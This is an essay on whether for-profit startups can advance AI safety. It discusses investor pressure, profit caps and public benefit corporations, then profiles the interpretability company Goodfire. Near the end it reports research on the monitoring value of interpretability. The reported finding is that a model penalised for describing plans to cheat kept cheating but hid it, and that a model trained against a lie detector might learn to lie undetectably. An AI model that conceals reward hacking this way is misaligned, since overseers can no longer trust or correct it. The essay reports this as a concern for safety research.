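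Ralston's comparisons work best for failures that customers can see and that cost them money. An airline whose planes crash loses passengers, and regulators can ground its fleet. A business that uses an AI agent has similar reasons to pay for protection against leaked data. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a future system that escapes human control, since most of the harm would fall on other people. Ralston accepted much of this, writing that purely profit-driven solutions were unlikely to work for misaligned systems and mass surveillance, which required public money and international cooperation.

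BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses and helps people start companies, published a broader argument by Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes. They agreed that markets are terrible at pricing safety but thought companies could still spread it best. In their view, a research paper has to persuade an executive to care about an unfamiliar risk, whereas buying a product takes only a budget decision. They also argued that governments can require a safeguard once companies can buy it.

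Mawby and Landes also disagreed with people who focus only on the largest AI developers. A request to an AI agent passes through several companies' software, and each company could add a check, just as a shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank each have a chance to stop fraud in a card payment. This is a strong argument for selling safety tools to AI users, but it applies only to systems that go through those checks, and a model that a developer uses internally may never reach a customer's software.

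Supporters of for-profit safety companies thought revenue would show founders whether their work was useful, while a nonprofit could spend years on the wrong problem without finding out. Revenue shows what customers want, but sales of Aligned AI's gender-bias tools, for example, could have revealed little about whether the company's ideas would work on a very capable AI.

The essay also claims that companies fail visibly and that others can learn from it. The record so far is mixed. Conjecture published its disappointments in detail, but Encultured AI has never explained why it gave up its game. Mawby was himself building a safety company, and BlueDot counted at least four startups that came out of its course.

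Readers of the LessWrong version of *AI safety needs startups* raised a more basic objection. One thought AI's unreliability did much to slow its development, so if a startup sold the labs a better alignment technique, they might "race harder and keep the same risk". For example, if a tool halved the danger of each new model, a lab that then trained twice as many would face about as much danger as before. A co-author replied that labs race for money and national security, and would do so with or without better safety methods.

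Both views could be partly right. If fear of accidents hardly slows a lab down, removing some of that fear will not speed it up much. But a business that refuses to use an unreliable agent may buy it once a monitor makes it dependable, which would give the lab more money for its next model. Ralston hoped for this effect when he argued that safety would let people adopt AI faster.

Another reader thought safety companies had a very bad record and almost inevitably made things worse. The author knew of only one strong example, Anthropic, and did not think one case established a pattern. Conjecture, Aligned AI and Encultured AI do not fit the reader's description, since their more common problem was achieving less than they had hoped.

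### Weiss on structures meant to protect the mission

Several people in the debate trusted a company's legal structure to keep it honest. Weiss examined the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic and doubted that such arrangements would restrain profit-seeking insiders as much as supporters claimed.

Current investors gain power as a startup's cash runs down between rounds, because their refusal to put more money in would discourage other investors. Weiss illustrates this with a company whose director cares only about society. The company could add a safety feature to a finished product, which would raise the product's value to society by 10 but make it slightly less profitable. Its investor threatens to let the company close, which would be worth 0 to society, unless it releases the product immediately.

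| Value to society without the feature | Value with the feature | What the director would do freely | What the director does under the threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Release nothing (0) | Close (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Add the feature and release (5) | Close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Add the feature and release (15) | Release without it (5) | 10 |

In the last row, the director has full legal control and good intentions, yet still releases the less safe product because a company that has shut down would do even less good. The example assumes that nobody else will invest and that the investor would let the company fail and lose its own stake. These assumptions fit a small startup that is nearly out of cash much better than one with eager investors or large sales.

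Employees, as well as funders, can have power over a company's board. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so on 17 November 2023. But it could not run the company without its staff, and nearly all of them threatened to leave. Microsoft offered Altman a job, and five days later the board took him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats.

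Weiss also argues that investors can get around profit caps, which limit only what they earn from their shares. A technology company that invests in an AI developer may care more about getting early access to the developer's models or selling it computing power, and a cap does not affect either.

A cap can also make owners more cautious with money. Suppose investors can choose between a certain return of 15 times their investment and a 10% chance of 200 times. The gamble returns 20 times on average without a cap but only 10 times with a cap of 100 times, which makes the certain return worth more. Weiss concludes that capped investors may oppose safety work that costs money now and pays off much later. But the same caution could make them less willing to gamble on building a dangerously powerful system, so a cap could either help or harm safety.

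Outside directors may be honest but know too little about the technology to spot a danger. Weiss thinks unusual structures also put off investors, so that most startups would make fundraising much harder in exchange for weak protection. The PBC, at least, doesn't seem to put investors off. Someone from Fulcrum Research, a safety startup, wrote in a comment on *The case for AGI safety products* that no investor in the company's first round had seemed to care that it was a PBC. Apollo was offered more money in its first round than it could accept. The investors may have known how little the form restricts a company, which would fit Weiss's view that it offers little protection. Founders who want stronger limits could use ordinary contracts to give safety-minded shareholders a veto over particular decisions.

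### Goodfire

Goodfire started in San Francisco in 2024 and sells interpretability tools, which are much closer to alignment research than Conjecture's transcription service was. Hobbhahn named it as an example of the kind of company he wanted. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated mission is to understand and deliberately design superintelligent AI. Sharkey, who had worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, later joined Goodfire.

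Goodfire has had no trouble raising money. Lightspeed Venture Partners led its first round, of $7 million (Deng, 2024, *Goodfire raises $7M seed*). It raised another $50 million in April 2025. A third round, of $150 million in February 2026, valued the company at $1.25 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform*). The three rounds total $207 million, about 14 times the publicly known funding of Conjecture, Aligned AI and Encultured AI combined. At least in this case, investors have paid for interpretability research on the scale AE Studio hoped for.

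Goodfire sells both research and tools. Its main product in 2026, Silico, is an AI agent that investigates a customer's model. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, the customer sets a research goal, and Silico plans the experiments, runs them and returns results that people can inspect. Some of Goodfire's work has little to do with controlling advanced AI. In the company's *Announcing our 50M Series A*, a co-founder of the Arc Institute said that Goodfire's tools had helped the institute's scientists extract new biological concepts from a model trained on DNA.

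Goodfire also publishes research. In September 2026 Ai2, a nonprofit that openly releases its models and training methods, described how Goodfire had used its models and methods to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested fixes that kept the model's broader gains in capability. This work helps alignment because a developer can remove the cause of a problem before training another model. It also helps anyone who wants a better product, so capability spillover is part of what Goodfire sells.

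Other Goodfire research challenged the idea behind sparse autoencoders, that single neurons are too muddled to interpret. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher, published a 26,000-word essay about an early image-recognition model, arguing that a neuron responding to both cars and cats was detecting a V shape common to both. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that some researchers were delighted, but that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understood less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models.

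Goodfire's researchers studied language models that use only part of the network for each word. When they switched off the weakest 92% of the neurons' activity, the models' prediction error rose by just 2.9%. A few neurons therefore account for most of a model's predictive accuracy at any moment, which should make them easier to study. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but noted that nobody could tell whether it applied to the large labs' private models. Alignment researchers also want to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, and an explanation that fits a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text may fail there.

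The main dispute concerns Goodfire's plan to use interpretability during training, which it calls "intentional design". According to Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, members of the safety community debated whether this would weaken interpretability as an independent check. If developers train a model to avoid an internal pattern that a tool has linked to lying, the model may stop lying, or it may learn to lie in a way the tool cannot detect. OpenAI found a similar effect in March 2025. When it penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

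Developers could reserve some detection tools for testing models rather than training them. But customers may pay more for a better-behaved model than for a warning about bad behaviour, so Goodfire has a commercial reason to favour using the tools in training.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand why its models had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman and other leaders spoke to Goodfire several times, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. One reader of AE Studio's 2024 argument had expected the large developers to want alignment companies within three to five years and warned that founders hoping to sell to them would have a reason to keep their discoveries secret.

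A sale could bring Goodfire's methods into the training of some of the world's strongest models. It could also leave other developers without them, including Anthropic, a Goodfire investor. Because Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, its board could refuse a sale for that reason, but February's investors would then give up a roughly fourfold gain in less than a year.
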